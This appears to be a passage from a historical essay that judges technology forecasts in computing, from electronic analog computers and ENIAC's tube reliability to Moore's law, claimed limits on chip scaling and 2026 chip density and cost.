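output voltage = −(1/RC) × ∫ input voltage dt

A resistor of a million ohms and a capacitor of a millionth of a farad give an RC of one second, so a steady input of one volt changes the output by one volt every second. If the capacitor is 1 percent too large, the output changes about 1 percent too slowly. Engineers connected such units with cables in the same kind of loop that Bush had made with shafts.

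Early electronic integrators were much less precise than mechanical wheel-and-disc integrators and could integrate only over time, but they displaced the mechanical analyzers because they were smaller, cheaper, faster and easier to move. A forecaster who tracked only precision would have missed the shift to electronic machines.

According to the Computer History Museum, the Navy sponsored the Reeves Electronic Analog Computer (REAC) to simulate guided missiles, and customers had installed more than 60 of the commercial version by 1950, the year Caldwell spoke with Weaver. Boeing and Goodyear built their own analog computers. *General-purpose electronic analog computing* (Small, 1993) identifies aircraft and missile design as the main source of demand.

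Speed was one attraction of analog machines. Bissell cites a missile simulation that took about one minute on the Navy's analog equipment, while the digital calculation used to check it took 60 to 130 hours. All the units in an analog machine work at the same time, so a bigger problem needs more units but not more time, whereas a digital computer of the period did its arithmetic one step at a time.

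The comparison leaves out setup time. In *Analog/hybrid* (1970), Rubin, who worked at the manufacturer Electronic Associates, recalled that an early machine could solve a complex set of equations in five milliseconds but might need several days of rewiring before the next problem. If rewiring takes 72 hours and each analog run one minute, while each digital run takes 60 hours, the digital computer finishes a single run 12 hours sooner, though programming time could cancel that lead. But aircraft designers mostly wanted many variations on one problem. For 100 runs with different wing stiffnesses, the analog computer would need about 74 hours and the digital one 6,000.

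Engineers cared less about precision than mathematicians did. *Electric Analog Computer (1949)*, G. D. McCann's description of a machine at the California Institute of Technology, states that most engineering analysis needs accuracy no better than one percent. Rubin reports that errors on medium-sized problems were about 5 percent in the early 1950s, and that experienced users did not much mind because some of their input data could be wrong by a factor of two. The mathematician John von Neumann, who was building a digital computer, warned in several speeches that analog errors would exceed tolerable limits. He had a point about long calculations. An error of 1 percent in a missile's range is 1 km over 100 km, but 80 km over 8,000 km.

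Engineers also liked being able to turn a knob and watch the simulated aircraft respond, and they could connect real control equipment to the simulation. Lundberg (2005) explains that in the late 1950s, digital computers were too slow for such tests and analog ones were too inaccurate for long-range trajectories. Engineers therefore used hybrid computers, in which analog circuits simulated a missile and its control surfaces while a digital computer calculated its position. The two parts needed converters to exchange data, and manufacturers first sold electronic analog-to-digital converters for this purpose.

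Small transistorised analog machines spread through laboratories in the 1960s and 1970s. Bissell finds that, with a few exceptions, analog computers had gone out of use by the mid-1970s, and he gives no single cause. Digital processors became faster and easier to use, which removed analog's main advantages. Digital computers also had a much larger market, especially in business, so their makers could spread development costs over many more customers. In 1970, Rubin blamed analog computers' reputation for inflexibility on how long they took to switch between problems, and he still hoped this could be fixed.

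### When did the shift happen?

Owens writes that the Rockefeller analyzer became technically obsolete after the war. But Care and Small stress that analog and digital computers coexisted for decades, and Care cites Small's finding that analog computing had significant uses well into the late 1970s. The two accounts are compatible because Owens describes one mechanical machine, which faced both analog and digital electronic rivals, while Small follows the electronic analog computers that came after it.

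Vahrenkamp goes further and argues that mathematicians pushed fast digital computers on an aircraft industry that had not asked for them. As evidence he cites a 1955 survey in which 70 of 80 types of digital computer used slow, cheap magnetic-drum memories. The survey suggests that many buyers cared more about price than speed, but they were still choosing digital computers.

| Test for the shift from analog to digital | Date |
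|---|---|
| First general-purpose electronic digital computer in operation | 1945–46 |
| MIT's leading analog laboratory gives up on its machine | 1950 |
| Engineers split simulations between analog and digital computers | about 1960 |
| Analog computers go out of general engineering use | mid to late 1970s |

Even the last date leaves out some stragglers. One analog computer, the Anacom, was still working at an engineering company in Pittsburgh in 1991.

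The incumbent technology can also differ by task. Care calls analog the dominant hardware for automatic computing between 1920 and 1940, but offices were already using many desk calculators, nearly all presumably digital. Analog was the incumbent for differential equations but never for office arithmetic. None of Nordhaus's seven stages is analog, so a forecaster who used only his series would miss the competition between analog and digital.

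The success of a fifteen-year forecast depends on which task it covers. A forecaster in 1946 would probably have been right to predict that digital electronics would do most of the world's automatic arithmetic by 1961, but would have been wrong to predict that aerospace engineers would have given up analog computers by then. Vahrenkamp notes that NASA installed a large new analog computer at Langley Field in 1961 for the Saturn V rocket.

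## Forecasting devices and demand: the first electronic computers

The electronic computers that overtook MIT's analyzer ran on vacuum tubes, which most engineers in 1943 did not trust in large numbers. Judging such a machine in advance meant forecasting both how the device would behave and how many people would want to use it. Experts had quite different records on these two kinds of forecast.

### Why tubes switch faster than relays

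In a relay, current in a coil pulls a metal arm against a contact, and the arm needs a few thousandths of a second to move and settle. In a vacuum tube, a hot filament gives off electrons that travel through a vacuum to a metal plate. A small voltage on a wire grid between the filament and the plate stops the electrons or lets them through. Since only electrons move, a tube can switch in about a millionth of a second.

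The best-known early machine to use tubes for general calculation was ENIAC, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer. The physicist John Mauchly and the engineer J. Presper Eckert designed it at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School of Electrical Engineering. The US Army paid for the machine because it needed trajectories for artillery firing tables.

ENIAC added by counting, like a geared calculator. Ceruzzi (1983) explains in *Faster, Faster* that each decimal digit had a ring of ten flip-flops, the two-state circuits that physicists already used to count particles. To add 3 to a ring that stood at 5, the machine sent it three pulses, and the "on" state moved to 8. The pulses came ten microseconds apart, and a whole addition took 200 microseconds. The designers set aside 70 of those microseconds for carrying, although their tests showed that even a carry through all ten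 digits took no more than 25.

*Description of the ENIAC and Comments on Electronic Digital Computing Machines* (Eckert, Mauchly and colleagues, 1945), written when ENIAC was nearly finished, gave the machine's multiplication time as about 3 milliseconds. Electromechanical machines took half a second to five seconds, so ENIAC multiplied roughly 170 to 1,700 times as fast.

### Why experts expected ENIAC to fail

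A particle counter can miss an occasional particle with little harm, but a computer that loses one digit may ruin the whole calculation. Tubes also failed more often than other electronic parts, so engineers put them in sockets. Ceruzzi mentions that in wartime Germany a proposal for a computer with about 2,000 tubes was rejected as too ambitious. The British codebreaking machine Colossus already worked with about that many, but it was secret. ENIAC's first plans called for 5,000 tubes, and the finished machine had over 18,000, partly because the Army asked for twice as many adding units.

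George Stibitz, a government adviser on computing projects who had designed relay computers at Bell Laboratories, was among the doubters. According to *The Electronic Computers, Part 3*, an online history, the established engineering authorities were sceptical partly because the Moore School was not an elite institution and even the electronics company RCA had struggled with fairly simple counting circuits.

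The reliability problem is easy to work out. Suppose that a tube lasts 2,500 hours on average, which is an assumption for illustration and not a measured figure. Then

failures per hour = 18,000 ÷ 2,500 = 7.2

or one failure about every eight minutes. If finding and replacing the dead tube takes an hour, the machine works only 12 percent of the time.

Even this would not have made ENIAC useless. Ceruzzi calculates from multiplication speeds that ENIAC could do in one hour what the Bell Model V, a large relay computer, did in fifteen days of round-the-clock work, so eight minutes would equal two days. The doubters were right to ask how long the machine would run between failures, but they should also have asked how much it would calculate in that time.

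### How Eckert lowered the failure rate

A tube is most likely to fail when it is new, when it is very old, or when it is switched on and its filament heats suddenly. Eckert's team therefore tested the tubes, ran them well below their rated current and voltage, and almost never turned the machine off. They also used each tube only as an on-off switch. A tube's signal weakens with age, but a circuit that only has to distinguish on from off can tolerate a good deal of weakening, the same advantage that digital wheels had over analog ones.

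Other measures shortened repairs. The tubes sat in plug-in units of several dozen, so the staff could swap a faulty unit for a spare and look for the dead tube later. Neon lamps showed what each flip-flop held, and an operator could run the machine one pulse at a time to find a fault.

Eckert and colleagues pointed out that tube failures were easier to detect than relay failures. A relay usually fails briefly, when dust gets between two contacts, and then works again, so an error may go unnoticed. A failed tube usually stays dead, and a test problem with a known answer will probably reveal it. They admitted that information on tube failures was very rough, and thought designers had probably preferred relays partly because they knew more about how relays failed.

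Ceruzzi reports that once the team left the tubes on all the time, ENIAC ran about twenty hours between tube failures. That is one failure in 360,000 hours of tube operation, 144 times better than the assumption above. The figure reflects how rarely tubes fail in the middle of their lives. It does not mean that any tube would have lasted 360,000 hours, which is 41 years.

If failures come at random and at a steady rate, the chance of finishing a job without one is e^(−job length ÷ average time between failures). The airflow case in the table comes from the 1945 report, which estimated that the job would take about half an hour.

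| Job | Chance of finishing if a tube fails every 8.3 minutes | Chance if one fails every 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One trajectory, 20 seconds | 96% | over 99.9% |
| One airflow calculation, 30 minutes | 3% | 98% |
| A 14-hour night without staff | practically none | 50% |

Relay computers could work through the night unattended, and ENIAC could not do so dependably.

The record got worse when the Army moved ENIAC to its Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland in the winter of 1946–47. U.S. Army Ordnance's *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps* (1961) blames tubes for 90 percent of the interruptions there. The cooling system could not cope with the warm, humid air, and heat shortened the tubes' lives. In 1950 the staff began to test tubes systematically, and they eventually removed about 3,000 of them from the machine. Towards the end ENIAC gave about 100 trouble-free hours a week,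 or 60 percent of the time. (The Army's total of 80,223 hours of operation up to 1955 is about as many hours as ENIAC can have had power, so it must include time lost to faults.)

### Marking the forecasts about ENIAC

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Would it help in the war? | Stibitz: no, it would take too long to build | It ran its first problem in December 1945 |
| When would it be ready? | Its builders: September 1944 | November 1945 |
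| What would it cost? | Budget: $150,000 | $486,804 |
| How long would a trajectory take? | Mauchly in 1942: a minute or two | 20 seconds |
| Would it run long enough to be useful? | Sceptics: probably not | About 20 hours between tube failures |

Stibitz was right about the date, while the builders misjudged both the date and the cost. Much of the extra cost came from the larger design. If the budget was for the 5,000-tube machine, it allowed $30 a tube, and the finished machine cost $27 a tube. In that case, the builders estimated the cost per tube quite well but underestimated how many tubes they would need.

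The sceptics were wrong about usefulness. The Moore School's differential analyzer took about fifteen minutes to calculate a trajectory, or twenty by Ceruzzi's account, so ENIAC was at least 45 times as fast. But setting up ENIAC for a new problem took a day or two of plugging cables. In one day of that setup, an analyzer that was already set up could calculate 96 trajectories at fifteen minutes each. ENIAC was still far quicker for a firing table, which needed trajectories for every angle of fire and many kinds of weather, but it was a poor choice for a short, one-off calculation.

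ENIAC was still needed after the war. Its first problem was a secret calculation for the hydrogen bomb, which nobody had in mind when the Army approved the project. A forecaster who correctly predicted that ENIAC would miss the war would have been wrong to conclude that it was not worth building.

### How many computers would anyone need?

The most famous forecasts of demand are also the least reliable as evidence. Douglas Hartree, who had built the Meccano analyzer and used ENIAC in 1946, supposedly said that three computers then under construction, at Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester, could do all the calculations Britain would ever need, and that nobody else would need a machine or be able to afford one. Aldermary's *Vannevar Bush, Douglas Hartree, Jack Howlett* reproduces the story in the first person but does not name the narrator. It was probably Vivian Bowden, who sold early computers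 for the British company Ferranti and told the story around 1970, about twenty years after the conversation.

The evidence for the other famous remark is weaker still. Thomas Watson Sr., the head of IBM, is supposed to have said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers, but Aldermary finds no record that he did. The story more likely comes from a 1953 shareholders' meeting, where his son described a sales trip for a new IBM computer, the 701. The company had visited 20 possible customers, hoped for five orders and got 18. It had underestimated the first sales of one model, not world demand for computers.

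The elder Watson's actions in 1947 do not suggest indifference to computers. According to History of Computer Communications, he was angry when Eckert and Mauchly, who now had their own company, agreed to sell a computer called UNIVAC to the insurer Prudential. He told his engineers to design something better within a week. They proposed a machine that stored data on magnetic tape, but he was too committed to punched cards, IBM's main business, to go ahead.

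Accounts also differ on how large the forecasting error was. According to Madnick (1973), in *Recent Technical Advances in the Computer Industry and Their Future Impact*, experts of the ENIAC period predicted that 100 such machines would serve the United States for the rest of the century. When he wrote, the world had fewer than 200,000 conventional computers, but still far more than the three, five or 100 that forecasters are remembered as predicting.

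Investors' decisions are better evidence of what people expected. The economist Kenneth Flamm reports in *Military Roots* that a common view at the end of the war was that the government might need several large computers and few others would want one. A group of Navy codebreakers who wanted to start a computer business approached seventeen companies and various individuals, all of whom declined to invest. The business, Engineering Research Associates, eventually found a backer with Navy connections and accounted for an estimated 80 percent of the value of computers sold in the United States up to 1952.

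Low forecasts of demand were reasonable if the amount of calculation stayed the same. The Army's ballistics laboratory had about 200 people calculating by hand or with desk machines, and a country might have had a few dozen such groups. Computers hundreds of times faster than relay machines could have done that work easily.

A faster machine changes which problems people attempt. The airflow problem in the 1945 report needed about 250 cases, or 125 hours on ENIAC. Eckert and colleagues estimated that an electromechanical machine would take about 8,000 hours, so engineers would have used a wind tunnel or fired real shells instead. A 1943 survey of computing needs would have recorded no demand for this calculation. Eckert and colleagues expected fast computers to open up problems in quantum mechanics, chemistry, astrophysics and weather forecasting, and they were broadly right. ENIAC was later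 used for work on weather prediction, atomic energy and cosmic rays. But their list was entirely scientific and did not include payrolls or insurance records.

### When pessimism turned into optimism

Schnaars and Carvalho (2004), in *Predicting the market evolution of computers*, concluded that experts failed to foresee how computers would change people's lives, but only before 1950, although famous mistakes make it seem that experts always underestimated computers. They used forecasts published between the mid-1940s and 1964 to compare two hypotheses, that nobody foresaw the potential of computers and that market forecasts are usually far too optimistic. After 1950 expectations soared, and the forecasts would have been far too high if sales had not soared too. According to a summary in the IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be*, they identified a pessimistic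 1940s, a wildly optimistic 1950s and a realistic phase from 1958.

The optimism of the 1950s came partly from people with something to sell. Haigh's *Chromium Plated Tabulator* describes how salesmen and enthusiasts told managers that the computer was revolutionary, while the machines in use still depended on punched-card equipment.

The forecasts that came true are not good evidence for trusting enthusiasts. Schnaars had earlier surveyed dozens of business and technology forecasts for a book. *Flawed Forecasts*, the Christian Science Monitor's review of it, mentions picture telephones and quadraphonic stereo among the products that were expected to take over but did not. Enthusiasm about computers was justified, but a forecaster would have needed other evidence, such as the falling cost of computing, to distinguish computers from the products that failed.

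### Forecasts that went better

In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing wrote that he believed computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits would be able to play his imitation game in about fifty years. In the game, a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person. People often praise the storage figure, which is close to the main memory of an ordinary new personal computer in 2000. Such a computer had 64 or 128 megabytes, or about half a billion to a billion binary digits.

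However, Turing was estimating how much memory the game would require more than how much people would own. If his figure of 10^9 digits is read as a forecast of the largest memories, it was far too low, since the Cray-2 supercomputer of 1985 already had more than ten times as much. The paper put the capacity of Manchester University's computer at about 165,000 digits, so reaching 10^9 in fifty years meant doubling every four years, which was cautious. He was much too optimistic about the programs. He expected that the average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes. No program in 2000 could manage that, though language models did in the 2020s.

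In May 1947 a member of the British parliament asked whether the country was building giant calculators like Harvard's Mark I and Mark II. Hansard (1947), the official record, reports the minister Herbert Morrison's reply that those were relay machines, and that the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington was planning an electronic one a thousand times as fast. His estimate was sound because electronic circuits had already reached such speeds. A machine that multiplies in 1 to 3 milliseconds is about 170 to 5,000 times as fast as electromechanical machines, using the 1945 range for their multiplication times. Morrison gave no completion date. The laboratory did not build the machine as first proposed, but finished a smaller one, the Pilot ACE, in 1950.

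Maurice Wilkes, who had led the computer project at Cambridge, looked further ahead in his lecture *Computers Then and Now* (1967), two years after Gordon Moore published the forecast behind Moore's law. Wilkes thought that any revolutionary advance would have to come from parallelism, the running of many operations at once, which integrated circuits made possible. It would be difficult to keep all that hardware busy, because highly parallel machines tend to be efficient only on the problems their designers had in mind. They would therefore be more specialised, and he thought recognising two-dimensional patterns was a promising use for them.

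Wilkes's forecast fits the GPU rather well, including its early success in image recognition. But he gave no date, and investors who followed his advice straight away would have waited decades for a mass-market product. He had also noted that cheaper integrated circuits would help conventional processors too, which might make the wait long.

In February 1973, Madnick expected main memory to fall from 10 cents a byte to 1 cent by 1975. Memory boards for hobbyists still cost several cents a byte in 1975, so small buyers probably got the 1-cent price a few years late. He thought the capacity of magnetic disks could grow perhaps another tenfold over five years before physical and mechanical limits began to bind. He expected the best of several rival technologies, including magnetic bubbles and electron beams, to be in full production within five years. But disks kept improving for decades. The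 largest disk module he described held 100 million bytes, and present drives hold more than 100,000 times as much. Magnetic bubble memory reached the market but never replaced disks.

Madnick was most doubtful about a forecast he quoted from someone else, that within 25 years a microprocessor might cost as little as $1 and execute 10 million instructions a second. He called estimates like this "strictly vague conjecture". An Intel processor of the time cost $30 and executed almost 100,000 instructions a second, so the forecast implied a 3,000-fold gain in instructions per dollar, or a doubling about every 2.2 years. Nordhaus's rates of decline in the cost of computing from 1972 to 1997 compound to a gain of about 150,000-fold. The comparison is rough, since Nordhaus measured whole computers and more than instruction speed, but the forecast does not look reckless.

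Madnick also explained why cheap processors alone would not make computers cheap. Manufacturing accounted for about 25 percent of a computer system's price. The processor accounted for about a third of the manufacturing cost, and its electronics for less than a third of the processor's cost. The electronics therefore made up less than 3 percent of the price, so even free chips would hardly have made a medium-sized system cheaper. Memory, cabinets and power supplies also had to get cheaper, and he expected them to.

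### From tubes to transistors

Many of ENIAC's difficulties came from the tubes' heated filaments. Ceruzzi lists ENIAC's power consumption as 150 kilowatts, including 80 for heating the tubes and 20 for ventilation and cooling. At 5,000 additions a second, that is 30 joules per addition, although the machine could sometimes do several at once. In 1948 John von Neumann thought computers were unlikely to exceed about 10,000 switching elements, or perhaps a few times that, as long as engineers kept to existing techniques. That condition mattered because a replacement for the tube already existed.

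Engineers at Bell Laboratories made the first transistor in December 1947. A transistor controls a current inside a small piece of solid material, so unlike a tube it needs no vacuum or heater. When Bell announced it on 30 June 1948, the *New York Times* gave it a few short paragraphs at the end of a radio news column on page 46. The brief coverage was understandable, because the first transistors were noisy, fragile and hard to make alike. It was also reasonable to expect transistors to be used in radio, since tubes were mainly radio parts and very few electronic computers existed. Hearing aids were among the first products to use transistors, in the early 1950s.

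Manchester University had a small experimental transistor computer working in 1953, and Bell Laboratories finished a larger one for the US Air Force soon afterwards. IBM still released a large new tube computer, the 709, in 1958. At the end of 1959 it delivered the transistor version, the 7090, which was about six times as fast. The first transistor machines in Nordhaus's series appeared about eight years after the transistor was announced, and transistors took about five more years to displace tubes from new machines.

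A forecaster in 1955 who knew nothing about transistors could still have forecast the cost of computing quite well. Extending Nordhaus's rate for 1945–55 by ten years predicts a 91-fold fall in cost, and the actual fall was about 70-fold. Unlike the arrival of electronics in the 1940s, the switch to transistors left the trend almost unchanged. Without transistors the trend would probably have slowed, because a computer much larger than ENIAC would have needed far more tubes, and each extra tube gave off heat and could fail.

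## Testing a claimed limit: forecasts that chips would stop shrinking

Around 1960, manufacturers learned to make several transistors and their wiring together on a single piece of silicon, called an integrated circuit or chip. From then on, the cost of computing depended largely on how many components would fit on a chip, so forecasters had to judge how long components could keep shrinking. Several experts estimated the smallest possible size, and manufacturers later made components smaller than those estimates.

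### Moore's two forecasts

Gordon Moore, then research director at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, made the forecast behind Moore's law in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). Adding components to a circuit spreads the price of the silicon and its package over more of them, but a bigger circuit is more likely to contain a defect that ruins it. At any date, therefore, the cost per component is lowest at some number of components. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965. It had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, so he forecast 65,000 components by 1975.

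According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through only five points, from 1959 to 1964. But he also checked that his forecast was physically possible. Existing methods could place 500 components along an inch, or 250,000 in a square inch, so the 65,000 he forecast would need only about a quarter of a square inch.

The most complex chip on sale in 1975 was a memory with about 32,000 components, half the number Moore had forecast. Since he had predicted a doubling every year, his ten-year forecast was off by one year. The comparison is slightly generous to him, because he had forecast component counts for the chips with the lowest cost per component and then checked them against the most complex chips. However, he expected the two counts to stay close.

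In Moore's *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), he split the growth since 1959 into its causes.

| Cause | Growth in components per chip |
|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20-fold |
| Finer lines | 32-fold |
| "Cleverness", mainly less wasted space | about 100-fold |
| All three multiplied | about 65,000-fold |

The 1975 memory chip had almost no wasted space left, so Moore thought cleverer design could increase the number of components per chip by only another factor of four. He expected the other two causes of growth to continue, so he forecast that growth would slow to a doubling every two years by about 1980. He also expected chips with several million components within ten years. One-megabit memory chips, with about two million components, arrived around 1986.

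In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), Moore reviewed his own forecast that growth would slow around 1980. It had instead slowed immediately. Inside knowledge had made his forecast worse. He had expected a later slowdown because he knew that Intel, the company he had co-founded, was developing memories with four and sixteen times the capacity. Intel never sold them because particles from the packaging material could erase the stored bits.

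The new rate was also a little too slow. Larger chips and finer lines had together given 640-fold growth in 16 years, or a doubling every 21 months. A 64-megabit memory chip, due on the market in 1995, has a transistor and a capacitor for each bit, or about 134 million components, which implies a doubling every 20 months from 1975. Moore's two errors happened to offset each other. His forecast of doubling every year to 1980 and every two years afterwards gives 190 million components for 1995, which is quite close for a twenty-year forecast.

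### Limits on the size of a transistor

A claim that chips cannot shrink further may rest on a law of physics, on a particular design, or on cost. No design can make a wire thinner than an atom. A transistor with a given insulator and pattern of impurities stops working below a certain size, but a different transistor may still work at that size. Engineers may also be able to make a smaller chip, but only at a price no buyer will pay.

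Wallmark and Marcus of RCA claimed in *Minimum Size and Maximum Packing Density of Nonredundant Semiconductor Devices* (1962) that physics set an absolute limit on device size. They concluded that a device in a medium-sized computer could not be much smaller than a cube 10 micrometres on a side. (A micrometre, or micron, is a thousandth of a millimetre.) The active parts of many existing transistors were already within two to five times that size.

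One reason forecasters expected a limit was random variation. A transistor depends on impurity atoms scattered at random in the silicon, so a volume that should hold N of them is typically off by about √N. At an illustrative concentration of 10^15 atoms per cubic centimetre, a 10-micron cube holds a million impurity atoms and varies by 0.1 percent. A 1-micron cube holds only 1,000 and varies by 3 percent, and the worst of 100,000 such cubes will be off by about 14 percent. Other reasons included cosmic rays, heat and the precision of manufacturing.

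The limit also depended on how reliable the computer had to be. Wallmark and Marcus assumed a computer with 100,000 components, none of them redundant, that ran for an average of a month between failures. Each component therefore had to average 100,000 months, or more than 8,000 years, between failures. They suggested adding redundancy to get round the limit. Electronics World's *Microelectronics* (1963) nevertheless drew the limit as a line at 10^13 parts per cubic foot on a chart of future circuit density.

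By 1975 the lines on Moore's memory chip were 5 microns wide. Critchlow, in *MOSFET Scaling*, attributes the shrinking of the 1970s to several changes, including thinner insulating layers, redundancy, and ion implantation, which fires a measured dose of impurity atoms into the silicon. The physical effects were real, as Intel's lost memories showed, but engineers found ways to tolerate them at much smaller sizes.

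Hoeneisen and Mead (1972), in *Fundamental limitations in microelectronics*, studied the MOS transistor, the type used in almost all chips today. A thin oxide layer insulates its control electrode, the gate, from the channel that carries current. If the transistor shrinks too far, the oxide breaks down or current leaks through the channel when the gate should block it. Hoeneisen and Mead concluded that the channel could be ten times shorter than in the smallest transistors of the day, and that a chip could hold 10 million to 100 million transistors per square centimetre.

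The forecast was optimistic. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 20,000 transistors per square centimetre, so the limit left room for growth of 500 to 5,000 times. Chips reached the top of the range in about 2005. The Computer History Museum's *1974* mentions the Cell processor for the PlayStation 3, which had 234 million transistors on roughly 2.2 square centimetres. Lower voltages made much of this growth possible, and engineers later went further with better insulators and with channels that stand up from the surface like fins.

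In the 1990s, the National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics* put the minimum length of a transistor's channel at about 100 nanometres. The figure assumed an oxide 3 nanometres thick and impurities spread evenly along the channel, and engineers changed both. *CMOS design near the limit of scaling* (Taur, 2002) described an uneven pattern of impurities that would allow shorter channels. By then, transistors with channels well under 100 nanometres were already on sale.

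Simple extrapolation gave better forecasts. *VLSI Device Trends and Limitations* (1988) found that the smallest features had shrunk 13 percent a year since 1958, and used that rate to forecast 0.5 micron in the early 1990s and 0.1 micron around 2000. Chips reached 0.09 micron in about 2003. Shrinking 13 percent a year from 0.5 micron in 1992 gives 0.1 micron in 2003, so the paper's rate was more accurate than its date for 0.1 micron.

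### The repeated end of optical lithography

Chip makers print circuits with light. They coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called a resist and project the pattern onto it. The finest line they can print is

line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle, and k depends on the resist and the rest of the process.

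The economist Rebecca Henderson, who interviewed more than a hundred people connected with the industry, found in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1994) that experts had been predicting the end of optical printing since 1977. They assumed k was 1 and the numerical aperture could not exceed 0.167. With the 0.436-micron light then in use, the finest line would be 2.6 microns wide. They doubted that the machines could use light with a wavelength much below 0.24 micron, so they put the limit at 1.4 microns. X-rays or electron beams, which have shorter wavelengths, would then have to take over.

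The figure of 0.167 came from a rule about focus. A lens gives a sharp image only over a certain depth:

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength ÷ (numerical aperture)²

Manufacturers wanted the depth of focus to be three times the line width. With k at 1, that requires a numerical aperture of 0.5 ÷ 3, or 0.167, at any wavelength.

Every number except the wavelength then changed. New machines focused light with lenses instead of mirrors, and Nikon and Canon made far better lenses than Western experts had thought possible. Chip makers learned to work with a depth of focus equal to the line width, which allowed a numerical aperture of 0.5. Better resists and process control cut k to 0.8 in factories and below 0.5 in laboratories. With 0.24-micron light, a numerical aperture of 0.5 and a k of 0.5, the finest line is 0.24 micron.

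By 1994 the experts had moved the limit to 0.2 micron and expected a replacement for optics at the leading edge within three or four years. Moore also had trouble believing that conventional optics would be comfortable at 0.18 micron, though he recalled that some people, himself included, had said the same about one micron. Factories passed 0.18 micron in about 1999 and kept using optics. They eventually used 0.193-micron light and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raised the numerical aperture to 1.35. With k at 0.27, this prints lines less than 0.04 micron wide.

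At that point engineers were close to a real physical limit, because k cannot fall below 0.25 for closely spaced lines printed in one exposure. They got around this limit by printing a layer in several exposures. From 2019 they also used extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 0.0135 micron. The experts of 1977 were right that chip makers would need a much shorter wavelength, but the change took about four decades. IBM alone had spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography by 1994.

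| Claimed limit | What the forecasters held fixed | When chips passed it |
|---|---|---|
| 10-micron devices (1962) | Reliability without spare parts, precision of manufacturing | by about 1975 |
| 10^8 transistors per cm² (1972) | Design of the MOS transistor | about 2005 |
| 1.4-micron lines (1977) | Lens size, focus margin, resist | mid-1980s |
| 0.2-micron lines (1994) | Optical wavelength and process | about 1999 |
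| 0.1-micron channel (1990s) | Even impurities, 3 nm oxide | about 2001 |

All five were mainly limits of design. The physics was correct, but the numbers in the equations described the technology of the day. A forecaster who meets a new limit can list the numbers behind it and ask whether anyone is working to change them. Henderson found that people in the industry had largely stopped noticing the numbers they were assuming, because years of steady improvement had made them seem like facts.

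### Density and cost in 2026

The names manufacturers give to each generation of their process, such as "2 nanometres", no longer refer to any length on the chip. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* gives estimates by the research firm TechInsights for the densest logic, the circuits that calculate. TSMC's N2 process has about 313 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 238 million for Intel's 18A and 231 million for Samsung's SF2. By these estimates, N2 is about 300 times as dense as the upper limit that Hoeneisen and Mead proposed.

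Density is still rising, but slowly. TSMC says its N2 process, which entered production in 2025, has at least 1.15 times the chip density of the previous generation (Lapedus, *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) gives 1.2 times for the next full step, A14, in 2028. At that rate, density would double about every eleven years. TSMC (2026) plans to follow A14 in 2029 with A13, which saves 6 percent of the area and so hardly changes the pace.

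On-chip memory has done worse. AI accelerators keep a lot of data next to their arithmetic circuits in static memory (SRAM), which normally uses six transistors per bit.

| TSMC process | Production | Area of one memory cell, square microns |
|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2020 | 0.021 |
| N3E | 2023 | 0.021 |
| N2 | 2025 | 0.021 |
| A14 | 2028 (planned) | below 0.017 |

After the N3E figure came out, WikiChip's *IEDM 2022* (2022) said that memory scaling had completely collapsed. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025) reports that N2 memory is still 12 percent denser than its predecessor, and Lapedus explains that TSMC achieved this by shrinking the circuits around the cells. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* had earlier reported an N2 cell of 0.0175 square micrometers, but TSMC later presented 0.021. The A14 figure, from a conference paper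 described in IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026), would make the cell nearly 20 percent smaller after eight years.

Memory that shrinks slowly limits the density of the whole chip. Bits&Chips' *Going from N5 to N3, SRAM barely scaled at TSMC* reports that logic became 1.6 to 1.7 times as dense between those generations. TSMC's standard mix is 50 percent logic, 30 percent memory and 20 percent analog circuits. If logic becomes 1.65 times as dense and the rest stays the same, the new chip takes up 0.5 ÷ 1.65 + 0.3 + 0.2, or 0.80, of the old area, so it is only 1.25 times as dense.

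By some accounts, cost per transistor, the subject of Moore's original forecast, has stopped falling. 3DTested's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports an analysis by Google's Milind Shah, who found that the decline stalled with the 28-nanometre generation of 2012. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, describes small declines until recently and an increase at N2 and its successor, A16.

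The change in cost per transistor depends on the price of TSMC's N2 wafers, which is disputed. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) describes two reports. In one, the price is 10 to 20 percent above the previous generation's roughly $20,000, and in the other it is $30,000. If transistor density is 1.15 times as high, the cost per transistor changes by between −4 and +4 percent at the first price and rises 30 percent at the second. Both calculations ignore differences in the share of working chips.

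### Is the present slowdown different?

History gives good reason to doubt forecasts that chips will stop shrinking. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015) reports that Moore himself had several times thought the limit had been reached. In 2004 the industry analyst Dan Hutcheson put his record against such predictions at 38 to 0, according to Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law*.

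But most of those predictions were made while density was still growing quickly, whereas growth has now already slowed. Cost also seems to matter more than before. A new generation of EUV machines has a larger numerical aperture, the same kind of improvement that kept optical printing viable in the 1980s. Intel plans to use them, but TSMC has no plans to before 2030, and its executive Kevin Zhang calls them "very, very expensive". Moore's 1995 concerns about money have held up better than his concerns about optics. He noted that a factory tool cost about $12,000 in 1968 and was projected to cost $12 million, and he expected finance to limit the pace of progress.

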